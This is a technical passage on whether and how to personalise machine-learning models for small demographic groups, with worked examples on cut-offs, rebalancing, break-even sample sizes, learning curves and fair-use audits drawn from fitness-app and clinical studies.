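Both views treat the recorded outcome as something to predict, but a step goal is also meant to change it. Yfantidou and colleagues note that an app could give women lower goals because they have historically been less active, or equally high goals to encourage them to do more. Lower goals could be self-confirming. If they lead women to walk less, the base rate in the next round of data will be lower, and a head tuned on that data will be even less likely to set high goals.

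It would be better to base the decision on how much a high goal changes what a person does. Suppose it raises the chance of an active day from 20% to 35% for one user and from 80% to 82% for another. The first user benefits more, yet a cut-off of 0.5 gives the high goal only to the second. Developers cannot learn these effects from past step counts alone. They would need to vary the goals, ideally at random and within safe limits, and compare the results. Predicting a disease is different because the prediction does not change whether the patient already has it, so an accurately recorded difference between groups is a much better reason for different predictions there.

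### Giving the group its own cut-off

The most direct remedy is to lower the cut-off for the tuned head. In the example, any value between 0.14 and 0.4 gives high goals to every minority member with the signal, so a cut-off of 0.3 restores the shared model's decisions exactly.

The tuning made the probabilities more accurate but left the order of users unchanged, so with a suitable cut-off the goals are the same as before. Tuning can improve the decisions only if it also changes the weights the head gives the features, as it might for people with a joint problem, for whom a busy day predicts a quiet one.

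The lower cut-off brings accuracy back down from 75% to 66.7%, and only 40% of the minority members who get high goals are active, compared with 67% in the majority. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does. A cut-off of 0.3 makes sense if wrongly giving an active person a low goal is at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as wrongly giving an inactive person a high one. For people with a heart condition, wrongly giving a high goal may be the worse mistake.

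Separate cut-offs also treat people differently because of their group, which may be unlawful in some settings. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in performance. That case concerned employment, so its relevance to a fitness app is unclear. A developer can sometimes avoid separate cut-offs by using one lower cut-off for everyone. In the example, 0.35 works for both groups, because the majority's own head gives 0.67 to people with the signal and 0.33 to people without it. With more varied signals, a common cut-off would usually change some of the majority's goals too.

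### Rebalancing outcomes within the group

Developers can instead rebalance the data before tuning so that half of the group's training examples are active days. *A Survey on Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a method in which each client does this by repeating examples of its rarer outcome or dropping examples of its more common one. In the worked example, the minority's head would then give 0.67 to people with the signal and 0.33 to people without it, and the usual cut-off of 0.5 would work again.

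The examples have to be balanced within the group. If all of the minority's examples are copied until the group is as large as the majority, its base rate stays at 25%, so a head tuned on them would still give nobody a high goal.

Rebalancing makes the probabilities wrong. The head now predicts activity on 47% of the minority's days, nearly twice the true figure, which matters if the app shows the probability to users or a doctor relies on it. *Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (2026) notes that after such resampling the intercept reflects the artificial proportion, and recalibrates it on the original data. But if a developer recalibrates the minority's head to its true base rate, the probabilities return to 0.4 and 0.14, and the high goals disappear again unless the developer also moves the cut-off.

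Resampling can also discard useful data. If a group has 400 examples and 100 of them are active days, dropping inactive days until the two are equal removes half of the data. Repeating the active days instead adds no new information, and the head may overfit to those 100 days. A separate cut-off avoids both problems, so it is usually the better choice when the developer knows each user's group and may legally use that information.

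### Reporting true positive rates beside accuracy

Neither remedy helps a developer who has not noticed the problem. The simplest way to notice it is to report each group's true positive rate beside its accuracy, for both the shared and the tuned model. In the example, tuning raises accuracy by 8 points but lowers the true positive rate from 67% to zero.

The same report should include the false positive rate, because a model can achieve a perfect true positive rate by giving everyone a high goal. Yfantidou and colleagues class a gap in true positive rates as a "what you see is what you get" measure and a ratio of false negative rates as a hybrid of the two views. The two measures differ less than these labels suggest, because a group's true positive and false negative rates always add up to 100%.

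True positive rates take more data to estimate than accuracy does. With 400 test days, of which 100 are active, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points for a true positive rate of 67%, compared with 5 points for an accuracy of 67%. True positive rates also depend on correct records. If an old phone misses half of a woman's steps, some of her active days count as inactive, and a low goal on those days looks like a correct prediction.

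## Checking group size: when a group has enough data for its own model

Tuning can make a model less accurate for a group even if the group's base rate matches everyone else's and all its records are correct. The group's head learns from the group's own examples, and if there are few of them, its weights partly reflect chance. Statisticians call the resulting loss of accuracy estimation error. Tuning helps only if this error is smaller than the error it removes by replacing weights that suit the average user.

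### The break-even group size

The comparison is simplest when the head predicts a number, such as tomorrow's step count, and squared error measures its mistakes. Suppose the features stay fixed, the outcome is a linear function of them plus random noise with variance *s*², and training finds the best-fitting weights without regularisation (any penalty or other limit on how closely the weights fit the data). If the features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, each of the head's *d* weights adds about *s*²/*n* to the squared error, where *n* is the number of examples from the group, so the error added by tuning totals about *d*·*s*²/*n*.

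Staying with the shared model costs *m*², the average squared difference between its predictions and those of the best possible head for the group. The noise affects both models equally, so they break even when

*d*·*s*²/*n* = *m*², or *n* = *d*·*s*²/*m*².

A head with 64 features and an intercept has *d* = 65. If *s*² = 1 and *m*² = 0.1, the group needs 65 × 1/0.1 = 650 examples. If it has 200, giving it its own head replaces a mismatch of 0.1 with an estimation error of 65/200 = 0.325. Including noise, the total error is 1.325 instead of 1.1, about 20% higher.

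This approximation underestimates the error that tuning adds when *n* is not much larger than *d*. For normally distributed features, a more exact estimate is *d*·*s*²/(*n* − *d* − 1), which gives 0.49 for the group of 200 and moves the break-even point to 716 examples. With fewer than 65 examples, infinitely many sets of weights for the head can fit the training data perfectly, including its noise.

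For yes-or-no outcomes, estimating *d* weights from *n* examples adds about *d*/(2*n*) to the average cross-entropy loss. In the earlier step-goal example, a perfectly trained head cut the minority's loss by 0.1, from 0.62 to 0.52. If that head had 65 weights, estimation error would cancel this gain for a group with 65/(2 × 0.1) = 325 examples, and a smaller group would have a higher loss than without its own head.

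The fewer weights a developer tunes, the fewer examples the group needs. If the whole mismatch of 0.1 lies in the intercept, *d* is 1 and the break-even point is 10 examples. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) work through a similar case in which two groups share every weight except the intercept. The part of a group's error that depends on its own size is then only *s*²/*n*, because both groups' data help to estimate the other weights. Even this small error can matter for a very small group. In their experiments, adding group attributes to the inputs could make predictions worse for groups with a small share of the data.

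Tuning only the intercept needs little data, but it can still harm a group. In the step-goal example, correcting the intercept to match the minority's average took away all of that group's high goals.

Fine-tuning that stops early changes the shared model less than the formula assumes, because it works much like blending the shared model with the group's own best fit. The penalty of 0.325 is for training all the way to that fit.

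### Why the minority has the most at stake

Before fine-tuning, the shared model already fits the majority better. If the features vary in the same way in both groups, the shared weights are the average of the two groups' best weights, weighted by each group's share of the data. With a minority of 10%, the shared weights are nine times as far from the minority's best weights as from the majority's. The mismatch is proportional to the square of this distance, so it is 81 times as large for the minority. If the minority's mismatch is 0.1, the majority's is about 0.0012.

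The table applies this to a small and a large dataset, again with 65 weights and a noise variance of 1. It also includes the shared model's estimation error, which is 65 divided by the total number of examples.

| All examples | Group (examples) | Error above noise, shared model | Error above noise, own head | Gain from personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Minority (200) | 0.1325 | 0.3250 | −0.1925 |
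| 2,000 | Majority (1,800) | 0.0337 | 0.0361 | −0.0024 |
| 20,000 | Minority (2,000) | 0.1033 | 0.0325 | +0.0708 |
| 20,000 | Majority (18,000) | 0.0045 | 0.0036 | +0.0009 |

Tuning hardly affects the majority in either dataset. It affects the minority far more, raising error when data are scarce and lowering it when data are plentiful. The average over all users shows little of this effect. In the smaller dataset, tuning raises total error by 17% for the minority but only 2% overall.

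A minority group's low share of the data is therefore not in itself a reason to avoid tuning, because what matters is how many examples the group has. Here, a group with a tenth of the data has enough if the full dataset contains 20,000 examples, but not if it contains 2,000.

### Estimating the mismatch before tuning

A developer knows *d* and *n* but not *m*². One clue to *m*² is how differently the frozen layers represent the two groups. Alloula and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' features fall in any given region. It ranges from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for no overlap. They compare only examples with the same outcome, so active days are compared with active days and inactive days with inactive days.

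If this distance is 0, the groups can differ only in their base rates. A given pattern of features then multiplies the odds of an active day by the same amount in both groups, and the two groups' best heads differ only in their intercepts. Tuning all 65 weights would add estimation error to the 64 weights that were already right.

Alloula and colleagues prove a limit on how much the mix of groups in the tuning data can matter when the distance is small but not zero. If the distance is at most ε, two heads tuned on different mixes can differ in accuracy for any group by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. The limit is loose. In a test with handwritten digits, the distance between low and high digits was 0.17, so under the limit a group's accuracy could differ by up to 34 percentage points even if overall accuracy were the same. Their finding that a larger distance goes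 with greater sensitivity to the mix is more useful in practice.

That finding also bears on which groups should get their own model. Alloula and colleagues tuned two large chest X-ray models and found that procedure type and image angle separated patients more than age, ethnicity or gender did. Balancing the data by procedure or angle raised groups' average accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Balancing one model's data differs from giving each group its own model, but both rely on the best head differing between groups. For a wearable, the same reasoning might favour tuning by device or by where people wear it.

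Estimates of the distance tend to be too high when a group has few examples, and the smallest group in the skin-lesion data had only 60. A small group can therefore seem to need its own head more than it does. Comparing the group's distance with the distance between two random samples of the same size from everyone's data would help show how much of it is due to chance.

### Counting people as well as records

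The break-even formula assumes that every record is independent, but one person's records from different days are similar. Thirty days of records from one person carry less information about a group than one day of records from each of thirty people. For estimating an average, a standard correction divides the number of records by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of records per person and ρ is the correlation between two records from the same person.

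The correction can be large. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (Kalpande, Shirke and Lone, 2026) used 6,424 mood reports from 17 students in Denmark, about 378 each. If ρ were 0.1, those reports would carry about as much information as 6,424/38.7 = 166 independent ones. The loss is smaller for weights on features that vary a lot from day to day within each person. Even so, a developer who put 6,424 into the formula would be far too confident about how well the head would work for a new Danish student.

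The number of examples of the rarer outcome also matters. Students in the same study rated their mood on a five-point scale, and those in India and Mexico chose the most negative rating only a few dozen times. Kalpande and colleagues merged the five ratings into three, partly for this reason.

Groups this small are normal in research on personal devices. In a review of the field, Yfantidou and colleagues found that papers reporting participants' gender averaged 395 people, 124 of them women. Only about one paper in ten mentioned race. Those that did averaged 625 people, 556 of them White, which leaves 69 for all other groups combined. Several papers in the review nevertheless split their data by gender, age, skin tone or a similar attribute to personalise their models.

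### Features, stopping points and validation data

A group with enough examples according to the formula may still not benefit from a new head, because the formula takes the frozen features as given, and those features come mainly from the majority's data. Suppose a burst of steps late in the evening predicts a quiet day for users with a joint problem but predicts nothing for everyone else. If these users supply a tenth of the examples, a feature for late bursts would reduce the overall training loss only slightly, so training may not create one. Without that feature, a new head can't use late bursts in its predictions.

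Let *f*² be the part of the mismatch that no head can remove. Tuning now leaves an error of *f*² + *d*·*s*²/*n*, so the break-even point becomes *d*·*s*²/(*m*² − *f*²). With *m*² = 0.1 as before, an *f*² of 0.05 doubles the break-even point from 650 examples to 1,300, and an *f*² of 0.08 raises it to 3,250.

Unfreezing lower layers would let the network learn the missing feature, but it also means fitting many more weights to a small group's data, which increases the risk of error. When Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch, a group's share of the data affected its results up to ten times as strongly as when they tuned only the last layer. Freezing the lower layers therefore limits how much a group's results can improve or worsen.

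The training settings can also favour the majority. Developers usually choose the learning rate, regularisation strength and stopping point that give the lowest average error, but small groups tend to overfit sooner. Suppose that after 3 passes through the data the error is 12.5% for the majority and 29% for a minority of 10%, which averages 14.15%. After 10 passes the errors are 12% and 33%, which averages 14.1%, so the developer trains for 10. This lowers the average error by 0.05 points but raises the minority's by 4 points. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) warn in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that standard regularisation is not guaranteed to improve fairness, or even to preserve it.

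Choosing a separate stopping point for each group requires validation data, which are examples set aside for comparing settings. If a developer sets aside 40 people from a group of 200 and the true error is 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The more settings the developer compares, the more likely it is that the best result was due to chance. If 20 settings all have a true error of 30% and the chance variation in their measured errors is independent, the lowest measured error will typically be about 17%. In practice, the settings are tested on the same 40 people and make many of the same mistakes, which makes this underestimate smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

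Cross-validation reduces the problem by using each example for validation in turn. Choosing one stopping rule for several small groups, based on their average error with each group weighted equally, also helps. Both methods should allow zero fine-tuning passes, which means keeping the shared model.

### Telling the causes apart with a learning curve

A group's head could perform poorly because it has too few examples, because the features are unsuitable, or because the outcomes are hard to predict. Each problem needs a different response, and more data of the same kind mainly helps with the first.

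Chen and colleagues split a group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. Bias is the error caused by the difference between the model's typical prediction, over many possible training sets, and the best possible model's prediction. Variance is the error caused by predictions changing with the training set. In the break-even formula, *s*² is the noise, *m*² is the shared model's bias for the group, and *d*·*s*²/*n* is the tuned head's variance.

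Noise and bias are hard to measure separately, but Chen and colleagues point out that the noise cancels when comparing two models that predict the same outcomes for the same people from the same inputs. A group's gain from personalisation is therefore the bias that tuning removes minus the variance it adds. Variance is easier to estimate than bias, because the developer can retrain the head on many random resamples of the group's examples and see how much its predictions change.

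A learning curve shows how a group's error falls as its training data grow. To draw one, the developer tunes the head on random subsets of the group's data, say 50, 100 and 200 examples, repeats this many times, and averages the error at each size on the same held-out people. Chen and colleagues fit each group's curve with α*n*^(−β) + δ, where *n* is the number of training examples. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, and δ is the error that would remain even with unlimited data.

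In the example with 65 weights, the average error would be 1.65 with 100 examples and 1.325 with 200. Under the formula, doubling the data halves the error above the floor, so the floor is 2 × 1.325 − 1.65 = 1.0. That is below the shared model's error of 1.1, so the head does worse because it has too little data, and more examples could make it worthwhile.

If the curve levels off just below the shared model's error, more data won't help much. The developer can then unfreeze some layers, or add inputs if a more flexible model does no better. If the curve levels off above the shared model's error, the problem is probably the training settings or tuning data that don't resemble the people in the test set. Given enough data from the same population, a tuned head should do at least as well as the shared one on the loss it was trained on, because training could have left the weights unchanged.

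Chen and colleagues plotted learning curves for a single model that used US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between women's and men's false negative rates shrank by 40%. They extrapolated the curves and estimated that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. With the full dataset, the false positive rates were 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, so more data would barely have changed that gap.

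Noise may explain part of the remaining difference in error between men and women. One method estimated the lowest achievable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Men were harder to predict, whichever model the researchers used.

Their hospital data also show that a small group isn't always served worse. A model that predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, although they made up only 3.4% of the patients and White patients made up 71%.

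Rolf and colleagues add a second quantity to the curve, because a shared model also learns about a group from everyone else. They model a group's error as

*A*·*n*^(−*p*) + *B*·*N*^(−*q*) + δ,

where *n* is the group's number of examples and *N* is the total. For a model trained on the group alone, the *B* term disappears. A large *B* term therefore means that the group would give up a lot by training separately.

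They fitted this model to the task of telling harmless skin lesions from malignant ones. For patients aged 55 and over, the *B* term was almost zero, so only data from their own age group seemed to help. For younger patients, both terms mattered. On these estimates, separate models would disadvantage the younger group more, even though the two groups are similar in size.

The fitted exponents suggest that estimation error can fall more slowly than the simple formula assumes. In the formula, this error halves when the data double. For the older skin patients, *p* was 0.20, so halving that part of the error would take 32 times as much data. Rolf and colleagues trained entire networks in that experiment and measured ranking errors, so the error of a tuned head may fall faster. Still, a group just short of the calculated break-even point could need far more data than the formula implies.

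Long extrapolations are also unreliable. In a test on book reviews, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 reviews to plan the best mix of two genres for a dataset of 40,000. Over ten repeats with different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. A learning curve is better evidence of whether the group's error is still falling than of its exact final value.

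### Groups that did better with their own models

Several studies have found that personalised or group-specific models beat a shared one, even for groups that look very small. How the studies split their data matters a good deal.

*CultureNet* (Rudovic, Utsumi and colleagues, 2018), the work on autism that inspired the fitness-tracker experiment, is an example. It estimated engagement from video of 30 children from Asia and Europe during therapy with a robot, using a network that adapts first to a child's culture and then to the child. Models trained without any of a child's data did poorly on that child, and adding a small amount of that data improved the estimates significantly. This supports adapting to individuals, but it doesn't show that a head for each culture would have been enough.

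In *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*, Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018) combined video, sound and wristband data from 17 children in Japan and 18 in Serbia. They fine-tuned a network in stages, by culture, then gender, then child. For 31 of the 35 children, its estimates of engagement agreed significantly better with human ratings than those of a network tuned on all the children together. The same was true for 24 children when estimating how pleasant their emotion was, and for 23 when estimating how intense it was.

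The exceptions included the only two girls in the Japanese group, for whom the personalised network did worse overall. The researchers attribute this to a lack of data, which made the network overfit when they tuned the girls' layers. The study had about 500,000 data points, or roughly 14,000 per child, so the girls' branch of the network probably had tens of thousands. But these came from only two people, in one 25-minute session each.

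The gains for the other children may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers split each child's data at random into training and test sets. If moments a second apart ended up in different sets, the network could do well partly because the test data closely resembled its training data.

The same question hangs over the largest comparison of group-specific models in phone sensing. Meegahapola and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, predicted the self-reported moods of 678 students in eight countries from data such as app use, location and nearby Wi-Fi networks. They trained a separate model for each country and compared these with a single model for all eight. (The review by Yfantidou and colleagues describes this as depression screening, but the students only rated their mood at that moment.)

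The country models did better on average than the single model, as long as half of each test student's reports were in the training data. They averaged a ranking score of 0.85 for telling positive from negative moods, compared with 0.83 for the single model. With neutral moods as a third category, the scores were 0.84 and 0.79. The second comparison is uncertain because the article elsewhere gives the single model's score as 0.86, which would put it ahead.

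The country models lost their advantage on students whose data was not used in training. On the two-category task, they averaged 0.51 and the single model averaged 0.52, where 0.5 is random guessing. A new user in Denmark would therefore not have benefited from the Danish model until it was trained on some of their own data.

The study also shows that a country may be the wrong size of group. On the two-category task, one model for Denmark, Italy and the UK scored 0.89, higher than Denmark's own model (0.83) or Italy's (0.82) and close to the UK's (0.91). A model for China, India and Mongolia scored 0.79, about the same as China's and India's own models but well below Mongolia's (0.85). Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that students' daily habits are more alike across western Europe than across those three Asian countries. In the break-even formula, combining groups increases *n*, but this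 helps only if the groups' mismatch with one another is small.

These scores don't show how much any one country gained from personalisation, because the article reports the single model's performance only for all countries together. The more recent study by Kalpande and colleagues has the same limitation. It used data from six of the eight countries, apparently from the same data collection, and trained personalised models without moving any data across borders. These models had an overall ranking score of 0.744 and beat a single model trained on everyone's data, but an overall score can't show whether personalisation helped India, which had 19 students and the fewest reports.

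When Chen and colleagues tried a separate classifier for each group in preliminary tests, errors rose for both groups. They attribute this to the smaller samples, since each classifier could learn only from its own group's data.

How much data a group needs also depends on the task. Suppose a hospital wants models that outline parts of the heart in scans, one for each patient group. Each training scan would have thousands of labeled points, and everyone's heart has much the same parts, so a fairly small group might be enough. A step-goal app gets one yes-or-no outcome per person per day, so it would need far more people in each group to learn as much.

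## Testing whether each group is better off than with the shared model

Break-even sizes and learning curves help a developer predict whether a group has enough data for its own model. To find out whether the group is actually better off, the developer has to test the shared and tuned models on the same people, who weren't in the training data, and compare the two models' errors for each group. Suriyakumar and colleagues designed such an audit for separate models and for models that take group labels as inputs. The audit uses only the models' predictions, so it works just as well for tuned heads.

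### Two conditions for the fair use of group data

People who tell a model their sex, age or HIV status expect more accurate predictions in return. Suriyakumar and colleagues turn this expectation into two conditions, which together they call fair use:

- **Rationality:** no group has a higher error under its personalised model than under the shared model.
- **Envy-freeness:** no group has a higher error under its own personalised model than under another group's.

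Checking tuned heads for envy-freeness means running women's data through the men's head and men's data through the women's head. A well-tuned head should work best for its own group. If the men's head works better for women than their own does, the women's head was probably tuned on too little data, or on data that don't resemble the women in the test set.

The conditions also affect whether people have a reason to report their group honestly. Suppose users can state their group, misstate it, or leave the question blank and get the shared model. If both conditions hold, a group's members can expect the fewest errors by answering truthfully. If rationality fails for their group, they can expect fewer errors by leaving the question blank, and if envy-freeness fails, by lying.

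This matters most when the information is sensitive or hard to get. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cancer model that needs the patient's tumour type, which takes a biopsy to determine. If patients with one type would get more accurate predictions from a model that ignores tumour type, patients should know this before agreeing to a biopsy.

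Both conditions concern a group's average, so a group can meet them even if some of its members are worse off. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore treat fair use as a minimum safeguard, not a substitute for consent. Whether a group meets the conditions also depends on the performance measure. The head that gave the minority only low goals in the earlier example would meet both conditions on error rate, but not on true positive rate.

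### Why combined groups need their own check

Suriyakumar and colleagues constructed an example with 101 people in which personalisation halves the total number of errors and still harms one group badly.

| Group | People | Actual outcome | Errors, shared model | Errors, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | All negative | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | All positive | 25 | 0 |
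| Older women | 25 | All positive | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | All negative | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | | 50 | 24 |

The shared model predicts a negative outcome for everyone, because negatives outnumber positives by 51 to 50. The personalised model is linear, so it can only add a fixed amount for each age or sex label. The amounts that correct the predictions for young men and older women also make the predictions for young women positive. Such a model must get one of the four groups wrong, and it makes the fewest errors when that group is young women, the smallest of the four.

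A separate head for each of the four groups would avoid the problem, since each head could learn its own group's outcome. Tuning by one attribute at a time, as in the MyHeart Counts experiment, would not avoid it. Of the 49 women in the example, 25 have a positive outcome, so a head for women would predict a positive outcome for all of them, and young women would again go from no errors to 24. An audit that compared only women with men would miss this, because women's total errors would fall from 25 to 24 and men's would stay at 25.

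The audit should therefore cover combinations of attributes, even if the developer used only one to define the groups for fine-tuning. But each added attribute makes the groups smaller, which makes their gains harder to measure.

### The audit step by step

1. Before training anything, set aside test data from every group and combination of interest. The shared model must not train on these people either.
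2. Train the shared model and keep an unchanged copy of it when tuning begins.
3. Run both models on each group's test data and calculate the gain from personalisation.
4. Run each group's test data through every other group's head and note any that does better than the group's own.
5. Test whether each difference is larger than chance would explain.
6. Allow for the number of comparisons.

Results on the training data cannot replace the third step. In another constructed example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, 60 of a group's 125 training examples are positive and 65 are negative, so the personalised model switches its prediction for the whole group from positive to negative. This lowers the group's error on the training data from 52% to 48%. But 52% of people in the group's wider population are positive, so the error there rises from 48% to 52%.

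The earlier sleep apnea figures are also training errors. The smallest of the six groups, 48 women under 30, had the largest gain, at 11.3 points, so a small group does not always lose. Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested this kind of model on held-out patients, after evening out apnea rates across the groups. In that test, overall error rose by 1 point, no group gained, and one group lost 9.6 points.

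Percentages can also make results from a few people look like a pattern. In the apnea training data, the 2.8-point loss for men under 30 comes from one or two of 49 patients, and the loss for women over 60 from about three of 123.

### Telling a real loss from chance

Both models make predictions for the same people, so comparing them person by person is much more precise than comparing two separate error rates. McNemar's test does this by counting only the people for whom exactly one model is right. If tuning did not change the group's error rate, each model should be right for about half of these people.

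Suppose a group has 200 people in the test set and the tuned head makes 10 more errors on them than the shared model, a loss of 5 percentage points. If the head got 11 people wrong that the shared model got right, and corrected 1 of the shared model's errors, a split at least this unfavourable would occur by chance only 0.3% of the time. If it got 40 wrong and corrected 30, the figure would be about 14%. The evidence for a loss is therefore far stronger in the first case. A head that starts from the shared weights and trains briefly tends to change few predictions, which makes any real loss easier to detect.

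The bootstrap is more flexible than McNemar's test. It draws 200 people at random from the group's 200, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gain, thousands of times. If the tuned head does at least as well as the shared model in only 2% of the samples, chance is unlikely to explain the loss. The method works for any measure, including true positive rates. It can also draw each person with all their days, instead of drawing single days. A step-goal app needs this because days from the same person are similar, while McNemar's test assumes that every record is independent.

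The bootstrap can overstate the evidence for a difference when the models rarely disagree. Suppose the tuned head adds three errors among the 200 people and fixes none. About 5% of bootstrap samples will leave out all three, so the loss looks borderline significant. The exact version of McNemar's test gives 12.5%, because if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, all three would favor the shared model one time in eight.

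Both tests are used here to check for harm, and finding no evidence of harm does not show that the group gained, especially if the group is small. Suriyakumar and colleagues let the developer choose whether to require evidence of harm before dropping a personalised model or evidence of a gain before using group data at all. Because the shared model is already available, requiring evidence of a gain seems the better default for a group with little data.

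The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. Six groups need 6 comparisons with the shared model and 30 with one another's heads, 36 in total. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an audit will produce nearly two false alarms on average even when there are no real differences. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 36, so a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.14%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the audit to at most 5%.

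Correcting for multiple tests makes the audit miss more real losses. A false alarm often does little harm here, because the group just keeps the shared model, so an uncorrected warning may be reason enough to keep it. The correction matters more when a developer picks out one group from many and announces that tuning harmed or helped it. A claim that every group gained needs no correction, because each group has to pass its own test, but small groups will seldom pass.

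### Losses and gains in six clinical datasets

Suriyakumar and colleagues ran their audit on six medical datasets with three kinds of model (logistic regression, random forests and neural networks). They personalised each in three ways: adding a label for each attribute, adding a label for each combined group, and training a separate model for each combined group. They trained the separate models from scratch, and their neural networks had hidden layers of only five and two units, so the audit did not test fine-tuned deep models.

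The researchers also evened out the outcomes across groups beforehand, because unequal outcomes could cause what they considered trivial violations. Differences in base rates therefore shouldn't explain the losses they found.

In four of the six datasets, the standard set-up (logistic regression with a label for each attribute) led to a statistically significant violation of fair use on error for at least one group. Some of these violations could be false alarms, because the researchers used a 10% threshold. Without a correction, six independent tests at that level have a 47% chance of at least one false alarm.

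Separate models had larger effects in both directions. The table gives their gains on test data, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Patients | Overall gain, logistic regression | Best group | Worst group | Worst group, random forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | +7.0 | +21.7 | −7.8 | −6.0 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock (eICU data) | 1,341 | −0.9 | +13.0 | −8.6 | +0.4 |
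| Death after cardiogenic shock (MIMIC data) | 5,289 | +2.2 | +7.9 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Heart disease | 181 | +2.6 | +10.6 | −8.4 | −18.6 |
| Death in intensive care (MIMIC data) | Over 21,000 | +3.2 | +20.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Death in intensive care (SAPS data) | 7,797 | +0.4 | +3.5 | −23.3 | 0.0 |

Separate logistic regressions lowered overall error in five of the six datasets, but they also left at least one group worse off in five of the six. The two MIMIC datasets, which are fairly large and divided only by age and sex, had almost no losses. A large dataset is little help to a group that makes up a tiny part of it. The SAPS data are larger than one of the MIMIC datasets but are divided by age and HIV status, and one group lost 23.3 points.

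The results depended as much on the type of model as on the data. With separate random forests, no group did worse than with the shared model in four of the six datasets, including the SAPS data. With separate neural networks, every group in the apnea data did worse, one of them by 50.5 points. But the network results deserve little weight, because even the shared network was wrong about 62% of patients in the SAPS data, which is worse than guessing.

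The reported gains from separate models may be somewhat overstated. The researchers describe balancing the outcomes before they describe splitting the data. If they worked in that order and balanced by duplicating patients, copies of the same patient could have ended up in both the training and test sets. A developer can rule this out by splitting the data before balancing it.

No personalisation method was safest in every case. In the eICU data, logistic regression with a label for each attribute harmed older men. Using a label for each combination of attributes avoided that harm but harmed older women. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that checking for such losses is the most reliable way to avoid them.

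### An audit of a kidney-injury model

Suriyakumar and colleagues looked more closely at a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients on continuous dialysis will die. They divided 2,066 patients into six groups by sex and race (white, Black or other). They then compared a shared logistic regression with one that had labels for sex and race, and with a separate model for each group.

| Group | Error with labels | Gain from labels | Gain from a separate model |
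|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.5% | +3.5 | +33.1 |
| White women | 21.9% | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Other women | 20.4% | +6.6 | +9.1 |
| Black men | 29.4% | −2.7 | +15.6 |
| White men | 21.9% | +8.1 | +3.7 |
| Other men | 25.3% | −1.9 | +1.3 |

Overall, the labels lowered error by 1.4 points, but they raised it for Black men and for men in the "other" category. The model also violated envy-freeness, because men in the "other" category would have had 5.6 points less error if they had reported either of the other two races.

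For Black women, the model with labels was wrong more often than a coin toss, even though it was slightly better than the shared model. A group can therefore gain from the labels and still get useless predictions, so an audit should report each group's error beside its gain. A separate model was far better for Black women, which suggests that their features predicted death differently and that shifting the score up or down could not correct for this.

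These figures come from a small test set, a fifth of the data, or about 413 people across six groups. Even if Black men made up a quarter of it, their loss of 2.7 points would reflect fewer than three people. Suriyakumar and colleagues report both losses among men as statistically significant, but the result could easily change in another sample. The gain of 33.1 points for Black women is less likely to be due to chance alone, though its exact size is very uncertain.

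The audit is relevant to a dispute in medicine about "race correction", the practice of adjusting a prediction for the patient's race. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that a clinical model should use race only if there is evidence that this improves its predictions. They would still collect data on race, because it is needed to check how well the model works for each group, and they would tell patients that this is why it is collected.

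### How small a gain a dataset can reveal

Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked how much data it takes to show that personalisation benefits every group. They summarise an audit by the smallest gain across the groups, which they call the "benefit of personalization". A positive value means that every group gained.

In their example, a logistic regression classified people in US census data using labels for sex, race and immigration status. On 24,720 people held out for the audit, the labels lowered overall error by 0.2 points, but six of the eight groups did worse with them. The worst-group gain was −2.8 points, for 667 non-white men. Overall error fell because the largest group, with 60% of the people, gained 0.4 points and another group gained 2.8. One group of 248 women lost 1.2 points in the audit after gaining 1.1 on the training data.

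The lowest measured gain among several groups tends to underestimate the true lowest gain, because picking the lowest figure favors those that noise has pushed down. If tuning has no effect on any of six groups and each measured gain has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest will be about −2.5 points on average. A slightly negative lowest gain is therefore weak evidence that tuning harmed that group.

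Monteiro Paes and colleagues study the limits of a test that must decide whether at least one group loses or every group gains at least a chosen amount, ε. It can err by approving a model that harms a group or by rejecting one that helps them all. They average the two error rates, so a coin toss would average 50%, and calculate the lowest average error that any test could guarantee whatever the data are like. With 50,000 people and an ε of 1 point, they conclude that an audit can cover at most three yes-or-no attributes. With one record for each of the world's 8 billion people, it could not cover 19.

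Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, tightened this result and extended it to predictions of quantities. For yes-or-no predictions with *d* groups of *m* people each, their formula gives a score of at least

½ × (1 − ½√(((1 + ε²)^*m* − 1)/*d*)).

Two yes-or-no attributes make four groups. For a score of 25%, the square root must equal 1, so (1 + ε²)^*m* = 5 and

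*m* = log 5 / log(1 + ε²).

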